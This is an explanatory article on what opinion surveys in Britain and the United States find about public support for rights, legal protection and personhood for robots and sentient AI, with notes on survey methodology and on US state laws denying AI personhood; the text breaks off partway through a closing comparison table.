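# Public attitudes toward rights for robots and AI systems: what surveys find and what predicts acceptance

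## What surveys mean by rights for robots and AI

A small field of opinion research examines public attitudes toward rights for robots and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers in Britain, the United States and several Asian countries have asked the public whether machines should have the kinds of rights people have, whether they one day will, and which rights those would be. Many questions mention both robots and AI, though people usually think of a "robot" as a machine with a body and "AI" as software. "Rights" is harder to interpret, because two respondents may give the same answer when one is thinking of a ban on kicking household robots and the other of a chatbot that votes.

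### Moral consideration, rights and personhood

Moral consideration means taking a being's interests into account for its own sake, whether or not the law protects them. Many philosophers think it depends on sentience. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) define sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. They prefer the term to "consciousness", which has many meanings in the literature.

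Bans on cruelty to animals are the usual example of moral consideration written into law, but lawmakers have passed them for different reasons. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, dates the first US state cruelty laws to 1821 and notes that legislators often meant them to protect public morality and owners' property. Many of today's laws protect animals for their own sake. Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, asked online respondents about eleven possible rights, including protection from cruel treatment. They took that right from the robot ethicist Kate Darling, who argues that people who are violent toward social robots may become violent toward one another. As with the animal laws, someone who agrees that robots deserve protection from cruelty may be concerned for the robot or only for other people.

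Legal rights are claims that a court or public authority would enforce on the holder's behalf. A company can sue a supplier that breaks a contract because the company has legal personhood, the status of being able to hold legal rights and duties. New Zealand law gives the same status to the Whanganui River, as Lima and colleagues point out. Legal personhood does not require feelings, and the rights that come with it vary. Companies, for example, can own property and sign contracts but cannot vote.

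Human rights are the rights people hold because they are human, and the clearest example is the right to life. Lima and colleagues adapted this right for AI as the statement that no one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs. That is a much stronger right than the power to sign a contract. Legal writers capture this difference by separating "natural" personhood, which humans have and which carries fundamental protections, from "juristic" personhood, which companies have. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose both for AI. They argue that natural personhood requires the right kind of consciousness, which they think current systems very probably lack.

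How rights and personhood relate is disputed. The orthodox view, which Liebman traces to the jurist John Chipman Gray in 1909, is that a person is anything that has legal rights or duties. This definition fits neither animals nor infants. If rights exist to protect interests, then cruelty laws give animals rights, yet American judges refuse to treat animals as persons. Infants would have no rights if rights exist to protect free choices, but they are regarded as persons. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki therefore treats personhood as a bundle of separate "incidents", none of which is necessary or sufficient on its own. They include the power to sue, liability for crimes, protection of one's body and the ability to own property.

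On Kurki's account, an AI system could have a few legal protections without being a legal person, which is roughly the position of animals now. Idaho, for example, prohibits cruelty to animals and also bars them from legal personhood. Similarly, it is consistent for a survey respondent to favor protecting a sentient machine from harm while opposing legal personhood for it.

*Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* suggests that lay respondents may understand the word "person" differently from lawyers. In its survey of 1,061 US adults, about a third accepted or leaned toward the view that sentient AI includes at least some "persons". In a separate survey of more than 500 US law professors, just over 6 percent counted any artificially intelligent beings as persons under the law. The lay respondents were also told to assume an AI that feels pleasure and pain, which probably accounts for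 some of the gap.

### Four questions that polls blur

A poll item on AI rights can touch on any of these, and often on more than one:

- Does any AI system have a mind now?
- Could an AI system ever have one?
- If it did, should it have rights?
- Will society in fact grant rights to AI systems?

Experts disagree on the factual question of whether machines have minds or could have them. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a 2026 summary of a report on US state bills, describes two camps. One starts from computational functionalism (roughly, the view that the right computation is enough for a mind, whatever hardware runs it) and concludes that conscious AI may be possible soon. The other holds that consciousness requires biology.

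Researchers usually ask whether machines should have rights if they are sentient, which is a question of values. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which the Sentience Institute has run in the United States since 2021, includes the statement "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs". Someone who is certain that no machine will ever feel anything can agree with this statement, so agreement is not evidence of support for giving rights to today's chatbots.

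A 2021 British survey asked people whether they agreed with a forecast, "I believe that one day we will have to extend human rights to robots" (the human rights item). Agreeing with it does not necessarily mean supporting rights for robots, since someone who dreads that day could also agree.

Surveys can ask how much the law protects AI or how much it should, and the answers can differ widely. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* asked the same people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much their legal system protects the welfare of sentient AI and how much it should. The averages were 24 and 50. Given a vaguer question about AI and legal protection, respondents might have answered either one.

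A respondent can hold almost any combination of these beliefs. For example, someone may think that today's chatbots feel nothing, that some future machine might have feelings, that such a machine should be protected from cruelty but not allowed to vote, and that politicians will grant it far too many rights.

### Why pollsters began to ask

A 2017 draft report of the European Parliament proposed "the status of electronic persons with specific rights and obligations" for advanced robots. Experts objected, and according to Lima and colleagues, the final report referred to "a specific legal status" for sufficiently autonomous robots. Much of the dispute was about who pays for damage. Supporters thought a legal status could close a gap in responsibility when a learning system does something that no human could foresee. Critics answered that makers and owners would use the robot's status to avoid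 responsibility, and that nobody knows how to punish a machine. Lima and colleagues traced the controversy to the proposal and designed their survey to add the public's view.

In mid-2022 the debate turned to whether AI systems have feelings, when Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and needed legal protection. He lost his job, and the claim made news around the world. A few months earlier Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, had written that large neural networks might already be "slightly conscious". Anthis and colleagues report that the first wave of the AIMS survey ran in November and December 2021, about seven months before Lemoine's claim, so his claim did not prompt the survey.

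Some American state legislatures have meanwhile moved to deny AI legal personhood. Idaho's *House Bill 720*, which the governor signed on March 31, 2022, also predates the LaMDA affair. It denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". According to Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, the dispute was mainly about animals and nature, and AI was close to an afterthought. AI became the main target from 2025. As of September 1, 2026, they counted bills in twelve states since 2022 and laws in four: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

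The four laws vary more than Alexander and Caviola, who oppose the bills, suggest when they describe them all as bans on AI personhood. The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024), in force since May 1, 2024, prohibits courts, legislatures and other rule-making public bodies in the state from granting or recognizing AI personhood. Its definition of personhood covers the rights and obligations of both individuals and other legal persons, so it also rules out the kind of legal status companies have. Idaho's law is also a prohibition.

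North Dakota's law is milder. The bill began as a prohibition, but legislators removed that language, as Liebman recounts. The version passed in 2023, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, only excludes AI from the general definition of "person" in the state code. Tennessee adopted a similar definition in April 2026, with votes of 93 to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). "Person" in the Tennessee code now excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine".

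Lawmakers in other states have proposed related measures. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but Oklahoma was not among the four states with laws in September. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" and rule out marriage to one. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel has requested a bill for 2027 that would prevent offenders from shifting the blame onto an AI system, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*.

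Sponsors of state bills to deny AI personhood cite religion, child safety and the wish to keep humans answerable for harm. The Oklahoma sponsor, Cody Maynard, told reporters that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would" (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). AI systems had no rights to lose, so the laws' main effect is to stop judges from recognizing any later. Lopsided votes in a legislature are a poor guide to public opinion, particularly about a machine that can suffer, a possibility most of these lawmakers reject from the outset.

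### How to read the figures

Most of the findings come from agree-disagree scales. Respondents rate a statement on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", often with five or seven points. An odd number of points leaves a midpoint, "neither agree nor disagree", which attracts people with balanced views, people who do not care and people who have never thought about the issue. Some questionnaires offer "don't know" as a separate answer.

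How analysts treat "don't know" and similar answers can change the topline, the result for the whole sample. Suppose 35 percent agree, 45 percent disagree and 20 percent don't know. Agreement is 35 percent of everyone but 44 percent of those who gave an opinion. The survey *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* offered no midpoint on its personhood and lawsuit questions. It added "accept" to "lean towards" and took the more cautious option of dividing by all responses, including answers such as "it depends" and "insufficient knowledge".

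Surveys use two main kinds of sample. For a random sample, the pollster draws people from the population, for instance from a list of addresses, so that everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys. Panel companies can pick members who together match the country on a few characteristics, such as age and sex, and may sell the result as a "representative sample", but the members are still volunteers and may be more comfortable with technology than the rest of the population. Lima and colleagues recruited 1,270 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. They found similar views when they repeated the study with 164 US residents whom the survey firm Qualtrics had recruited to resemble the population more closely, but with so few people in the second group, only a fairly large difference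 would have shown up.

Weighting corrects for known differences between a sample and the population. If women make up 60 percent of the respondents but 51 percent of the population, the analyst counts each woman's answer as 0.85 of an answer and each man's as about 1.2. If 20 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men agree with a statement, overall agreement is 24 percent before weighting and about 25 percent after. Weighting cannot correct for a difference that nobody measured, such as respondents' unusual interest in robots.

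The margin of error describes how far a result might stray through the luck of the draw. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, 34.9 percent of the 1,061 respondents thought that sentient AI should have the right to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases. The standard formula gives a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The researchers instead used the bootstrap, in which a computer draws thousands of new samples from the existing answers and records how much the share varies. This gave nearly the same range, 32.2 to 37.7 percent. The margin is larger for subgroups, at close to 10 points for 100 people and about 6 points for the difference between 500 men and 500 women. These margins don't include errors from the question's wording or from who joined the panel.

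To find out who agrees, researchers look for predictors, which are characteristics statistically associated with the answer. Regression can examine several predictors at once. Suppose men agree more often than women, and more of the men have studied engineering. A regression that includes both sex and education estimates the difference between men and women with similar education, which researchers call "adjusting for" education. When the answer is simply agree or not, they often report an odds ratio. The odds are the share who agree divided by the share who do not, so if 20 percent of one group agree, an odds ratio of 1.5 means that about 27 percent of the other group do. A difference is "statistically significant" when chance alone would rarely produce one so large, conventionally less than one time in twenty. In a large sample, even a tiny difference can be significant.

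The association between a personal characteristic and survey answers depends on what else is in the model. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* found liberals more likely than conservatives to count some sentient AI as persons, but political leaning was the only characteristic in that regression. If the liberals in the sample were younger, age could explain some of the result. Adding age would test that, but the model would still omit anything the questionnaire didn't ask about, and it could not show that political leaning caused the difference. Adjustment can also hide a real difference. If fewer women than men study engineering, and engineers answer differently, adjusting for education removes part of the gap between the sexes, even though women and men in the population still answer differently.

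## The British question about extending human rights to robots

The human rights item comes from a survey that was mostly about religion. Theos, a Christian think tank, and the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge wanted to find out what people in Britain disagree about when it comes to science and faith. Funded by the Templeton Religion Trust, they interviewed 101 experts and commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey the public. *‘Science and Religion’* (Spencer and Waite, 2022) presents the main findings, many of which concern older disputes such as evolution and the Big Bang. A few lines of the questionnaire were about robots, while the whole questionnaire had more than 200 questions and statements, according to Spencer and Waite.

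### Who answered, and what they read

YouGov surveyed 5,153 UK adults online from May 5 to June 13, 2021. All of them belonged to its opt-in panel of more than 800,000 people. YouGov emailed randomly selected panel members a general link, which sent each person who clicked it to whichever survey most needed someone with their characteristics. People therefore had little opportunity to choose this survey out of a liking for robots.

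YouGov then weighted the answers to match the national population, a step for which it normally uses census data. The published figures are meant to represent adults aged 18 and over, but the youngest age group in the results starts at 16. Field's *Attitudes towards science and religion*, an entry in a catalogue of British surveys on religion, also gives the population as people aged 16 and over. A small number of 16- and 17-year-olds would hardly change the totals.

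In the Theos questionnaire, respondents saw a grid of ten statements in random order below the instruction "To what extent do you agree or disagree with the following statements?" One statement was "I believe that one day we will have to extend human rights to robots". Respondents could choose "strongly agree", "agree", "neither agree nor disagree", "disagree", "strongly disagree" or "don't know". The questionnaire does not define "robot" or "human rights".

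In the same grid, respondents also said whether they would like to live forever, clone themselves, be frozen after death or take a pill that made them good. The grid came straight after questions on the morality of embryo research, abortion and euthanasia. Some respondents may have been thinking about what is special about human life when they reached the item on robots, and others may have taken the whole grid as science fiction. The statements appeared in random order, so no single one always came just before the human rights item, but random ordering cannot remove the effect of the set as a whole.

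### The result

Theos published the robot results in May 2022. Waite and Spencer, in *Spiritual Silicon*, report that 17 percent agreed or strongly agreed with the human rights item and 56 percent disagreed or strongly disagreed. The other 27 percent chose the midpoint or "don't know". Since 11 percent of men and 15 percent of women said they didn't know, about 13 percent of the sample must have chosen "don't know" and about 14 percent the midpoint. Among people who took a side, 23 percent agreed.

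With a sample this large, the standard margin of error is about 1 percentage point for the 17 percent figure and 1.4 points for the 56 percent figure. Agreement was more common among men, younger people and those with more science education or science confidence, and it varied little with religion.

*Drivers?* (Waite and Spencer, 2022) gives results for other statements in the same grid, which help show how unusual the answers on rights were.

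| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Midpoint or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots will one day have a soul | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| We will one day have to extend human rights to robots | 17% | 56% | 27% |
| I would prefer a robot surgeon to a human one | 7% | 56% | 37% |
| I would consider getting an AI companion | 20% | 53% | 27% |

As many people rejected robot surgeons as rejected the human rights item, but 28 percent chose the midpoint for surgeons, twice the estimated share for rights. The midpoint is a natural answer for someone who doesn't mind who operates. It is harder to interpret for a prediction such as the rights item, because someone who thinks the future is impossible to guess could answer either "neither agree nor disagree" or "don't know".

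### What agreeing and disagreeing could mean

The human rights item is a prediction with no deadline, so people who expect robots to gain human rights in 2040 and people who expect it in the year 3000 should both agree. Taken literally, only people who think it will never happen should disagree. But few people answer surveys that literally, and a respondent who puts the chance at 30 percent would probably disagree too.

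The words "have to" suggest compulsion but don't specify its source. The pressure might be moral, if robots turned out to have feelings and people could no longer justify ignoring them, or it might come from court orders or demands by the robots themselves. People also say "have to" about things they would rather avoid, such as paying a fine. Someone who thinks a future society might grant the rights freely has no obvious answer to choose.

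Human rights are a demanding standard, and a person can reject them for robots but still think people should treat some machines decently. Many Britons seem to feel such an obligation. YouGov's *How much responsibility do we have to treat human-like AI well?* describes a separate poll about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that can think and learn like a human. More than half of Britons said humans have a "great deal" or a "fair amount" of responsibility to treat such a system well. In another survey, by the research company Public First, most respondents thought an AGI should not have human-level rights even if it were as smart as a human or could experience emotions in the same way. These results are compatible, although the two polls asked different people different questions.

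Respondents may also have understood the word "robot" in different ways. Discussing the AI companion statement, Waite and Spencer admit that it is "impossible to tell" whether respondents were thinking of a voice assistant such as Alexa, a robot pet or a self-conscious humanoid like the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. The same is true of the human rights item. In 2021 few people had held a long conversation with a chatbot, and many may have pictured a factory arm or a film character.

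Four imaginary respondents show how these ambiguities affect the result:

- Priya thinks that some robots will be able to suffer within her lifetime. She wants robots to have human rights and expects Parliament to come round to her view. She agrees with the human rights item.
- Colin thinks that robots are appliances and always will be. He also thinks that campaigners and judges will eventually force the government to give them human rights, which he would regard as a disaster. He agrees as well.
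- Margaret is sure that no machine will ever feel anything, so she expects the question never to arise. If she turned out to be wrong, she would want the law to protect a robot that could suffer. She disagrees.
- Owen thinks that robots may one day feel pain much as dogs do. He would support a law against cruelty to them, but he thinks human rights are for humans and expects the law to stay that way. He disagrees.

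Two of the four agree with the human rights item, which is a prediction. Only Priya would agree if the pollster instead asked whether robots should have human rights. Priya, Margaret and Owen would agree that the law should protect a robot from cruelty if it could suffer, but Colin thinks the idea is absurd. Agreement among the same four people is therefore 50, 25 or 75 percent, depending on the question.

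The British survey included no follow-up question to separate people like Priya from people like Colin, so the 17 percent could consist mostly of either. Support for robot rights could also exceed 17 percent, because a respondent who wants robots to have rights but thinks humans are too selfish ever to grant them would be counted in the 56 percent.

Waite and Spencer acknowledge part of this problem. They write that such data cannot show exactly what people mean by their opinions, let alone why they hold them, and they call the figures "a prompt for reflection, rather than a conclusion". But they sometimes conflate expecting robots to get rights with endorsing those rights. They describe the public as "resistant" to robot rights, although people can think robots won't get rights without opposing the idea. In presenting the paper, Waite and Spencer (2022) ask whether people think robots "should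 be accorded rights", a question YouGov never asked respondents.

In June 2022, shortly after Blake Lemoine claimed that Google's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, Theos' *Is there anybody in there?* (2022) cited the results on rights and souls and concluded that the British public seemed to be on Google's side. That is probably true of most people who disagreed that robots would one day have human rights, since they are unlikely to want those rights for a 2022 chatbot. But the other 17 percent didn't necessarily side with Lemoine. They had answered a question about "one day", a year before the controversy, and could easily have thought LaMDA was just a program.

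### The comparison with robot souls

The grid also included the statement "I believe that one day robots will have a soul". 5 percent agreed and 75 percent disagreed, including 51 percent who strongly disagreed. Waite and Spencer describe people as more receptive to robot rights than to robot souls, but the two statements are different sorts of prediction, because people could decide to give a robot human rights, whereas having a soul would be a fact about the robot.

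Waite and Spencer suggest that the gap also exists because more people reject the whole idea of a soul than reject the idea of human rights. An atheist who thinks nobody has a soul and a Christian who thinks God gives souls only to humans will give the same answer, that robots will not get souls.

The questionnaire did not ask whether respondents believe in souls, so the researchers could not test this suggestion properly. They used three substitutes. The first was belief in life after death. Among those who definitely believed in it, 62 percent strongly disagreed that robots will have souls, as did 59 percent of those who definitely did not, compared with 51 percent of the whole sample. The second was the statement that humans are "at heart spiritual beings". Strong rejection of robot souls was again most common among people who strongly agreed or strongly disagreed with it. The third was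 whether the idea that humans have a soul is compatible with science. People who thought it was incompatible were the most likely to reject robot souls strongly, but those who thought it was compatible were also strongly opposed.

Waite and Spencer conclude that disbelief in souls probably explains some, but not all, of the rejection of robot souls. That seems right, though the substitutes are weak evidence. In the first two, people at both extremes reject robot souls most strongly, but this could be because some people tend to choose the ends of a scale. A respondent who chooses "definitely" or "definitely not" about the afterlife may also be more likely to choose "strongly disagree" about robots, whatever they think about souls. The third substitute is weak because the questionnaire told people to answer "irrespective of your own beliefs", so an atheist could say that souls are compatible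 with science, and a believer could say that they are not.

Waite and Spencer cite a 2016 YouGov poll in which 37 percent of people definitely did not believe in an everlasting soul. Even if all of them disagreed that robots will have souls, they would make up only about half of the 75 percent who disagreed in 2021. The rest would either believe in human souls or be less certain. This estimate is rough because belief in the soul depends heavily on how the question is worded. A 2009 BBC survey found that 70 percent believed in a soul, while only 23 percent in the 2016 poll definitely believed in an everlasting one.

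The experts whom Spencer and Waite interviewed also disagreed about what a soul is. One called the immortal soul "a completely anti-scientific concept", while another said they did not believe in the soul and that Greek thought had imposed the idea on the Bible. A theologian described the view that the soul is not a separate part of a human being but an aspect that emerges from our physical nature. On that view, one can at least ask whether something similar could emerge in a complex machine, whereas engineering alone could never produce a soul if God adds it to the human body.

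The soul result is also a poor measure of what people think about robot minds. Fortuna, Gut and Wróblewski (2023) cite research showing that people think of the soul as separate from the mind. A respondent might therefore expect future robots to think, and even to suffer, and still be certain they will never have souls.

Most people who expect robots to gain human rights do not seem to expect them to have souls. Of all respondents, 17% foresaw human rights for robots, while 5% agreed that robots will have souls. Even if everyone in the smaller group also foresaw human rights, at least 12 of the 17 percentage points, or roughly seven in ten of those who foresaw such rights, came from people who did not agree that robots will have souls.

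## Support for legal rights when the AI is said to be sentient

The British questionnaire left respondents to decide whether a future robot would feel anything. AIMS, the US survey, asked whether respondents supported legal rights for sentient robots and AIs, not whether they expected such rights. In 2023, 38 percent of Americans with an opinion supported them, more than twice the 17 percent who agreed with the British human rights item. Most of that difference could come from how the two surveys asked the question and counted the answers.

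### How AIMS works

The Sentience Institute asked 1,232 US adults 86 questions in November and December 2021, then asked a new sample of 1,169 the same questions between April and June 2023. In June and July 2023, it asked another 1,099 people 111 related questions. The institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT* (2023) reports margins of error of about 3 percentage points.

The researchers weighted the samples to match census estimates for age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and income. According to the summary *Public opinion on AI safety*, they used raking, which adjusts for one characteristic at a time. The software might first give men more weight until they make up the right share of the sample, then adjust each age group the same way. Adjusting for age slightly changes the balance of men and women, so the software repeats the process until all six characteristics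 match the census figures. Raking only matches the totals for each characteristic, so a sample can have the right number of women and the right number of people over 65 but too few women over 65.

Respondents could see definitions of the main terms while answering. This matters because people use "sentient" loosely, sometimes for anything intelligent or self-aware. The AIMS definition points respondents toward feelings by mentioning happiness and suffering. But it still covers everything from a machine that is sometimes mildly pleased to one that can be in agony, so two people who read it may have pictured very different cases.

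The answer scale has three points for disagreement and three for agreement, with no midpoint. People who lean only slightly must choose a side or select "no opinion". The researchers leave "no opinion" out of the percentages, so if 38 percent agreed with legal rights for sentient AI, the other 62 percent disagreed.

The Sentience Institute is not a neutral pollster, since its stated aim is to build a better future for all sentient life and its researchers have published an op-ed titled "We Need an AI Rights Movement". But for *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) recorded their predictions before collecting the data and then released the data so that others can check the analysis, which makes the results harder to bias. Bias from question wording is harder to guard against, because a reanalysis can only use the answers people gave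 to the questions they saw.

### More respect than rights

In 2023, 71 percent of respondents agreed that sentient AIs "deserve to be treated with respect", while 38 percent supported legal rights for them.

One explanation is that respect requires little effort, while legal rights impose enforceable duties on other people. A person can respect something by being polite to it or not destroying it for fun, and people speak of respecting flags and graves, which have no interests. The statement also doesn't specify which legal rights it means. Agreeing was easier for respondents who thought of protection from torture than for those who thought of voting or owning property, and some of the 62 percent may have disagreed because they imagined all of these rights together.

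AIMS also includes statements about AI in general, and agreement is mostly higher when a similar statement specifies that the AI is sentient. This suggests that the sentience condition matters, because the statements being compared come from the same country and year. The difference is consistent with many people thinking that moral consideration depends on feelings. The figures for sentient AI are therefore a poor guide to what people think about AI in general.

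They are an even poorer guide to what people want for existing systems. In 2023, 20 percent of respondents thought that some AIs were already sentient, and 10 percent thought that ChatGPT was. So at most about a fifth of the public could both support legal rights for sentient AI and believe that an existing system qualified, and at most about a tenth could both support such rights and believe that ChatGPT qualified. The real shares were probably lower, since some people who believe that a machine has feelings will still oppose giving it rights.

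Sentience Institute describes the level of moral concern as surprisingly high, based on predictions its research team recorded before the 2021 survey. For each result, the team wrote down a range that it thought had an 80 percent chance of being right. Moral concern was higher than predicted. The surprise was genuine because nobody could adjust the predictions afterward, but it reflects the expectations of a small group of researchers. Someone who had expected most Americans to support legal rights for a machine that can suffer would find 38 percent surprisingly low.

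The 38 percent may understate support under the stated condition, because some people refuse to accept a premise they find absurd. When told to consider a sentient robot, they may picture an ordinary one. The figure may also overstate support, because it is easy to be generous to a being that doesn't exist. If sentient AI arrived, companies might object to the expense of protecting it, and experts would almost certainly disagree about whether it was sentient. AIMS respondents did not have to weigh either problem.

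### Supporting rights and a ban at the same time

In 2023, 69 percent of Americans also supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Supporting a ban is consistent with wanting respect and rights for any sentient AI that is created anyway, just as someone can oppose breeding dogs with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe and still want good veterinary care for the ones already born.

Concern for the AI can even be the reason for the ban, since someone who cares about it and expects people to mistreat it has a good reason not to want it built. The writer Ted Chiang argues that people should not create a sentient machine because they would inflict enormous suffering on it. In a December 2023 YouGov survey of 2,082 adults in Great Britain, 50 percent thought people would treat an AI poorly if it could think or feel like a human, and 15 percent thought people would treat it well.

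But support for banning sentient AI may have little to do with the AI's welfare. In the same year, 63 percent of Americans supported a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, a proposal that does not mention feelings. That is only 6 points lower, so general caution about powerful AI could account for most of both figures. Respondents' median estimate was that sentient AI would arrive in five years.

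People may also dislike anything that blurs the distinction between humans and machines. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025. Of these, 64 percent at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not, and 59 percent thought it will cross boundaries that should never be crossed. A respondent who feels this way could want to ban sentient AI without worrying that it would suffer or be dangerous.

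If 71 percent of people think sentient AI deserves respect and 69 percent would ban it, at least 40 percent must hold both views. Even if one in ten people had no opinion on each question and were left out of these percentages, the overlap would be at least 26 percent. The overlap between the 38 percent who support legal rights for sentient AI and the 69 percent who would ban it could be as low as 7 percent, or zero if one in ten had no opinion on each question. It is possible, though unlikely, that almost everyone who supports legal rights for sentient AI opposes the ban.

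Support for banning sentient AI does not imply opposition to AI in general. When Eom and colleagues asked whether creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits, 26.5 percent agreed and 49.5 percent disagreed. The newest polls also find more support for slowing AI than for stopping it. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* describes an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of Americans held that view. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults surveyed in September 2026 wanted to stop AI completely. These results are about AI in general, and opinion on sentient AI could have since moved either way.

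### Why 38 percent and 17 percent are hard to compare

Part of the gap between AIMS and the British survey arises because AIMS leaves out people with no opinion, while the British figure of 17 percent is a share of all respondents. Among the 73 percent of British respondents who took a side, about 23 percent agreed (17/73), which is a fairer figure to compare with the 38 percent in AIMS. This comparison reduces the gap from 21 percentage points to 15.

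Even 23 percent is not exactly what the British survey would have found with the AIMS scale. About 14 percent of the British sample chose the midpoint, which AIMS does not offer. With six options, those people would have had to lean one way or choose "no opinion". The result depends on what they would have done:

| What the 14 percent at the midpoint would have done | Agreement among those with an opinion |
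|---|---|
| All lean toward disagreeing | 17/87, or 20% |
| All choose "no opinion" | 17/73, or 23% |
| Split evenly | 24/87, or 28% |
| All lean toward agreeing | 31/87, or 36% |

The last row is unrealistic, because people who chose the midpoint are unlikely to all favor a statement that most others reject. An even split is plausible and would leave a gap of about 10 points. The denominator and the missing midpoint together might therefore explain about half of the original difference, or as little as a seventh.

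One can also add the AIMS respondents with no opinion back in. If they were 10 percent of the sample, overall support for legal rights would fall from 38 to 34 percent. It would fall to the British 17 percent only if more than half of the sample had no opinion, which is hard to believe. Something else must account for the rest of the gap.

The sentience condition is the most obvious possible explanation for the different responses to the British human rights item and the AIMS statement. Someone who is sure that no machine will ever feel anything, but would want the law to protect one that could, would disagree with the British item but could agree with the AIMS statement.

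The British survey also asked what will happen, whereas AIMS asked what respondents support. Among YouGov's British respondents, 53 percent saw a responsibility to treat an artificial general intelligence well, but only 15 percent expected people to treat a human-like AI well. If Britons are similarly pessimistic about rights, a question about what should happen would have produced a figure above 17 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the responsibility question described a system that can "think and learn" like a human, while the expectation question described an AI that could "think or feel" like one. Support can also be lower than a forecast, because some people who oppose robot rights may still expect them, for example if they think judges will force them on an unwilling public.

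YouGov's 53 percent also suggests that many people see some duty toward AI even when they aren't told it has feelings. They may assume that anything that thinks like a human also feels, or that intelligence alone deserves decent treatment. Some may also have thought it wise to be on good terms with an AI superintelligence, one more capable than the smartest humans, because 42 percent of the same respondents expected it to treat people poorly and only 15 percent expected it to treat them well.

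The two surveys differ in several other ways:

- AIMS asked about "legal rights", which could mean a few protections, while the British item asked about the more demanding "human rights".
- The British item mentioned only robots, while AIMS mentioned robots and AIs.
- The AIMS questionnaire was about AI, so respondents had some time to get used to the idea of machine minds. The British item came in a grid with cloning and freezing the dead.
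- The respondents lived in different countries.
- The British survey took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the AIMS figures are from 2023. Moral concern for AI rose between the first two AIMS waves, so the later date may explain some of the gap.

No study separates these influences. An experiment could at least test the wording by randomly giving each respondent one of eight versions of the statement. The versions would include or omit the word "sentient", say what should or will happen, and refer to legal or human rights. With 4,000 respondents, half would see "sentient", and the margin of error for the difference between the two halves would be about 3 points. The two groups would be alike on average in everything else, so a gap of 10 points could safely be attributed to the word. To measure the effect of country, researchers would need to run the same questionnaire in both places at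 the same time.

### What happens when people can choose limited rights

The British item and the AIMS statement each presented respondents with one proposal. In September 2025, Verasight, a US polling company, instead let people choose among different levels of rights by asking which of four statements came closest to their view. According to Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights*, 38 percent said some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, such as protections and obligations, while 34 percent said no AI should have legal rights, whatever its capabilities. Another 8 percent thought advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to those of humans, and 20 percent were not sure.

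This 38 percent matches the AIMS figure only by coincidence. Verasight's question was about very advanced AI and did not say that it could feel anything. More importantly, the result covers only 353 people who had used an AI tool for mental health or emotional support. Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025) reports 1,519 respondents in total, and its *Roughly three-quarters have never turned to AI for mental-health support* reports that only 22 percent of adults had used AI in this way.

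Of the 353, 46 percent favored limited or human-like rights. This group is about 22 percent of adults, so it contributes only about 10 percentage points to any national figure. National support could be closer to 15 percent or to 45 percent, depending on the views of the other 78 percent. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* presents answers from the same 353 people as the views of "Americans", which makes this limitation easy to miss.

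People who turn to a chatbot for comfort could well be more sympathetic to AI than others. But Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI for mental health feel little attachment* reports that 56 percent of these users felt little or no attachment to the AI they used most, while 16 percent felt very or extremely attached. People who use chatbots this way may also be younger than the average adult. In the full survey, 69 percent of people under 30 had asked a chatbot a question in the past month, compared with 41 percent of those aged 65 and over.

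The small sample of 353 people also means that the lead of limited rights over no rights could easily be chance. The two shares are less than 4 points apart. Verasight gives a margin of error of 6.8 points, and the margin for the difference between two answers in the same sample is larger, at roughly 12 points.

The limited rights option also combined "protections" with "obligations", so someone might choose it out of concern for the AI or because they want the AI held responsible for the damage it does. The second motive could be common. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 65 percent of people agreed that generative AI should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions, while only 20 percent agreed that it can distinguish right from wrong. So at least 45 percent would hold it responsible without agreeing that it can tell right from wrong. Many of them probably meant that the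 company should pay, but others may want a legal way to hold the AI itself liable.

Noble Predictive Insights got a very different result when it polled 2,585 registered voters for the news service The Center Square from June 1 to 4, 2026. According to *Poll* (2026), 77 percent thought AI should always be treated as a tool controlled by humans, 11 percent said advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12 percent were not sure.

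The table shows how much the figures vary, and how much of the variation remains once the undecided are left out.

| Survey | Who answered | Proposal | Agreement, everyone | Agreement, undecided left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British survey, 2021 | UK adults | Human rights for robots one day (a forecast) | 17% | 23% |
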